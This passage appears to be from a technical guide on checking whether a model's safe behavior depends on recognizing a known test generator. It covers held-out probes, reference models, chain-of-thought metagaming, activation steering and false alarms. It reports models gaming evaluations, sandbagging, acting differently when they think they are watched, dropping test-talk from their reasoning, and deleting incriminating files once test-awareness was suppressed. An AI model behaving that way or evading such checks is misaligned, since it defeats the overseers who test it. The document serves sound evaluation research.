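A gap in percentage points can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose the reference model fails 1% of known probes and 5% of held-out ones. Its gap is 4 points, the same as the tested model's, but it is five times as likely to fail a held-out probe as a known one. If that ratio held for the tested model, its 4% failure rate on held-out probes would imply about eight failures among the 1,000 known ones, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.03%. The verifier should therefore compare ratios as well as gaps, and treat the result as unclear if the two comparisons lead to different conclusions.

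An open-weight reference model released before the known generator existed can't have been trained on it, but it may be much weaker than the tested model and fail for other reasons. A newer model is a closer match, but its developer may have trained it on a public generator like Bloom. Using several reference models helps because they are unlikely to all have the same unusual gap.

### Changing the probes step by step

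A gap between two generators doesn't show what the model is responding to. The verifier can investigate this by taking probes that the model passed and gradually making them less like the generator's usual output. The opportunity to misbehave stays the same throughout. For example, the verifier could make these changes, keeping each one when adding the next:

1. Change the layout of the instructions and the order of the information.
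2. Rewrite the messages in the style of real users or operators.
3. Replace invented tool replies with replies from real software.
4. Move the scenario to a different setting, with different people and lower stakes.

Failure counts of 0, 0, 1, 12 and 13 out of 300, starting with the original probes, would suggest that the model relies on something about the invented tool replies. Counts of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 13 would be more typical of a model that becomes less reliable as inputs become less familiar. The reference model should get the same versions of the probes, because a change can also make a probe harder.

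Using the same 300 scenarios at every step makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that after one change, the model fails six scenarios it had handled safely and handles safely none that it had failed. If the change had no effect, each of the six failures would have been equally likely to appear before it as after it, so all six would appear afterwards only about 1.6% of the time.

Ferrara proposes a similar method that changes one kind of feature at a time, such as the wording of the prompt or the apparent identity of the user. If the model's behavior changed a lot for one feature and little for the others, that would show which feature it is responding to. The method works through a public interface, but nobody has validated it yet, and it can't detect a cue that the tester didn't vary. It can also miss a model that recognizes probes by any of several cues, which is a reason to run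 the cumulative version too.

The features worth changing may depend on the size of the model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and had another model classify the reasons they gave. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial details such as made-up names. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the question.

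Singh and Chaudhary also rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, replacing the features that gave them away. On average, the models reclassified only 48% of them as real use. These were small models, and larger ones probably depend even more on context. If new wording alone doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may still be recognizing the probes.

Telling the model that it is in real use is an even weaker change. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this still put the probability that they were in a test at 15% to 55%.

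Souly and colleagues point out that a task that makes a model suspicious in a test would probably do the same in real use, so the task itself is best left unchanged for as long as possible.

A sudden rise in failures still doesn't show why the model depends on the feature. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fragility, where a model has overfitted to regularities in the test, from strategic dependence, where it uses test cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. Both can produce the same failure counts, though reading the failures may help a little to tell them apart. A model that misuses a tool and causes harm by accident looks fragile, while one that skillfully carries out a banned attack is more worrying. But a model can misbehave skillfully without anyone having planned it, as when the CoinRun agents ran past the coin.

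### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers who compare models' abilities can deal with training aimed at a test differently, by giving every model that training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

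Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had been trained more on similar tasks. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, probably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

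The researchers then checked the method on a gap whose cause they knew. They gave some older models extra practice, which produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points over the same models without it. When both groups then trained on the same data, the gaps again almost vanished.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models had learned a type of question and not just memorized answers. They had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the grid puzzles). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked the same questions in MMLU's format, listing the answer choices and having the models pick one, and the newer models did much better. A verifier who changes only a probe's format could see a similar effect in a model whose developer never tried to cheat.

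The choice of practice data matters, though. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. In their alternative, the model practices on only one question with a known answer, then trains on the test questions themselves, with its most frequent answer to each counted as correct. This method removed most of an average 27-point gap between one model and versions of it that other researchers had trained further.

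Equal preparation works for testing abilities because a little practice can reveal an ability the model already has. A safety tester, however, wants to know how the model behaves without further training. If a verifier fine-tuned both the tested model and the reference model on thousands of safe responses, both might pass both generators. The gap would vanish because the training had removed the misbehavior the verifier was looking for, but the developer would still deploy the original model.

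Harmless training data can also erase safe behavior, and some models lose more of it than others. De la Fuente and Conmy gave two versions of their 32-billion-parameter model the same additional training on ordinary questions. One version had learned safe behavior only from example responses, while the other had first trained on documents describing the intended principles. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement in safety and the second had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single training run, but a verifier who compared only the retrained models could seriously misjudge the originals.

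It is safer to prepare only the reference model. The verifier trains a copy of it in good faith on the known generator's probes, then measures the gap between the two generators again. If the copy passes the known generator's probes but fails 4% of the held-out ones, honest training can produce the tested model's results. If it passes both, the tested model's gap is harder to explain by honest training. The verifier should try more than one training method, because results in Anthropic's honeypot experiments differed greatly depending on whether the example responses included ethical reasoning.

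### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A verifier that can see this text can check whether the model treats the probes as tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) studies "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a scenario will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of about the scenario itself. One model, for example, wrote about whether a "hidden evaluation" would catch it changing its answers.

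The share of alignment tests in which o3 explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant only to improve its abilities. Broader metagaming also increased in ability tests. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs, so a model can reason like this even if its developer never trained it on a verifier's generator.

The most useful comparison is between probes from the known generator and probes from the held-out one. If a model mentions tests in 40% of known probes and 5% of held-out ones, and fails mainly when it doesn't mention them, it may pass partly because it recognizes the tests. But misbehavior can rise even as a model talks about tests more. On one of OpenAI's tests, which checks whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid losing abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the end of ability training and o3's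 release, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A search for words like "test" isn't enough to find metagaming. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and OpenAI had to read a lot of transcripts to notice this. The model also often used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for things related to testing or deception.

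Reasoning that doesn't mention tests is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized them. On a test of whether o3 falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing about the grading.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. In every model, a simple detector could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, though not perfectly. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognized the test. The correlation between the internal signal and written remarks about being tested never exceeded 0.19.

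Comparing how often models mention being tested can also mislead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being in a test without being asked 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, the new model did about as well as earlier ones. It may have been more likely to mention tests without being better at recognizing them.

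### Looking inside the model

A verifier who has the weights can also suppress the internal signal that seems to represent being in a test. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, a useful case because the company had trained that model on generated honeypots.

A model internally represents the text it reads and writes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often link a direction in these numbers to a concept. Anthropic chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests. Ten came from a tool that breaks activations into recognizable parts, called features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". For the other four, Anthropic took pairs of sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real, and subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for the other.

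The researchers then pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time while it took the tests. They adjusted the strength by trial and error, because pushing too hard makes a model write nonsense.

| Test | Responses that normally mention a test | Normal misbehavior | Highest misbehavior with a signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generated honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
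| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but misbehavior increased for only some of them. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features equally strongly produced no misbehavior, which suggests that the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them. So recognizing a test may affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention the test.

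Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests. But even with the signals suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have become safer in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests. A model that behaves better when it notices a test also isn't necessarily being deceptive, since noticing the test might remind it of its principles.

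The method has several weaknesses. A direction that seems to represent tests might also represent caution or ethics, in which case suppressing it would make the model less safe for reasons unrelated to recognizing tests. Suppressing it may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When Anthropic looked at the natural behavior of an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be bad.

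Comparing against random directions is also a weak test, because random directions are almost unrelated to the behavior. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to make a model less sycophantic, and it had a larger effect than all 320 random directions. They also built 320 directions from the same example pairs after randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these had a larger effect than the real direction, so it failed the strict standard they had set in advance. Many of the swapped directions were still similar to the real one, so this second comparison may be too harsh, and a verifier should run both.

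A signal for tests suggests that the model learned the known generator if the signal is stronger on that generator's probes than on held-out ones, and if suppressing it causes failures mainly on the known generator. The presence of a signal alone isn't suspicious, since Heidari and colleagues found such a signal in two models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

A dishonest developer could also prepare a model for this check. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect directions added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of them and raised no false alarms. Detection extended to directions built by new methods only if they resembled the training directions, so the verifier should keep its directions secret and build them in several ways.

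### Ruling out false alarms

People should read all 12 failures from the held-out generator before accusing anyone, because automatic judges make mistakes, perhaps more often on unfamiliar scenarios. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores when asked again. The automatic judge that Luo and colleagues used agreed too poorly with human raters to pass the researchers' own check.

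If people reject eight of the 12 failures, the failure rate falls from 4% to 1.3%, with an interval from about 0.5% to 3.4%. The lower end of that interval is barely above the 0.3% limit for the known generator. The verifier should also have people read some of the passes from both generators, because missed failures on the known generator would make the gap look larger than it is.

Related probes also make the result less certain. If the 300 held-out probes come in families of five and results within a family are correlated at 0.5, they count as only about 100 independent probes, and the interval widens from 2.3%–6.9% to about 1.6%–9.8%. A small held-out test can miss a real problem. A model that fails 4% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 50 probes in a held-out test, but almost no chance of passing all 300.

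Some scenarios produce different results each time they are run. Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied most for scenarios in which the behavior appeared to a moderate degree on average. A verifier should therefore repeat any scenario that seems to show a sudden change in results. Trying more variations also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 64%.

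The hardest false alarm to rule out is one caused by honest safety training. Anthropic itself reported that Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar gap between tests like those it trained on and unfamiliar situations. A developer that can show when and why it trained on similar cases deserves some credit, but the 12 failures remain even if the explanation is completely innocent.

### Result patterns and what they support

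The table assumes that people have confirmed the failures and that the verifier has used enough probes.

| Result | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes both generators | Its safe behavior isn't limited to the known generator | Whether it relies on a feature that both generators share |
| The model passes only the known generator, and untrained reference models do about equally well on both | Training has made it unusually safe on the known generator | Whether the developer intended this |
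| The model passes only the known generator, and untrained reference models have a similar gap | The held-out generator is harder | Whether the failures it reveals would also happen in real use |
| A reference model trained in good faith on the known generator has the same gap as the tested model | Honest but narrow safety training could explain the gap | Whether the developer's training was in fact honest |
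| Failures jump after one change to the probes, but not in reference models | The model's safe behavior depends on what changed | Whether this is fragility or a deliberate switch |
| Failures rise gradually as the probes change | The model is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs | Whether it is also responding to several cues at once |
| The model mentions tests mostly on the known generator, and fails mainly when it doesn't mention them | Recognizing a test may be helping it pass | Whether recognition causes the good behavior |
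| The model never mentions tests | Very little | Whether it recognizes them without writing about it |
| Suppressing the internal signal causes failures, and both kinds of control direction have much smaller effects | The model passes partly because it recognizes tests | Whether the signal also represents caution or ethics |
| Suppressing the internal signal has no effect | Recognition may not matter much | Whether the verifier chose the right signal, and whether the developer trained the model to notice such changes |
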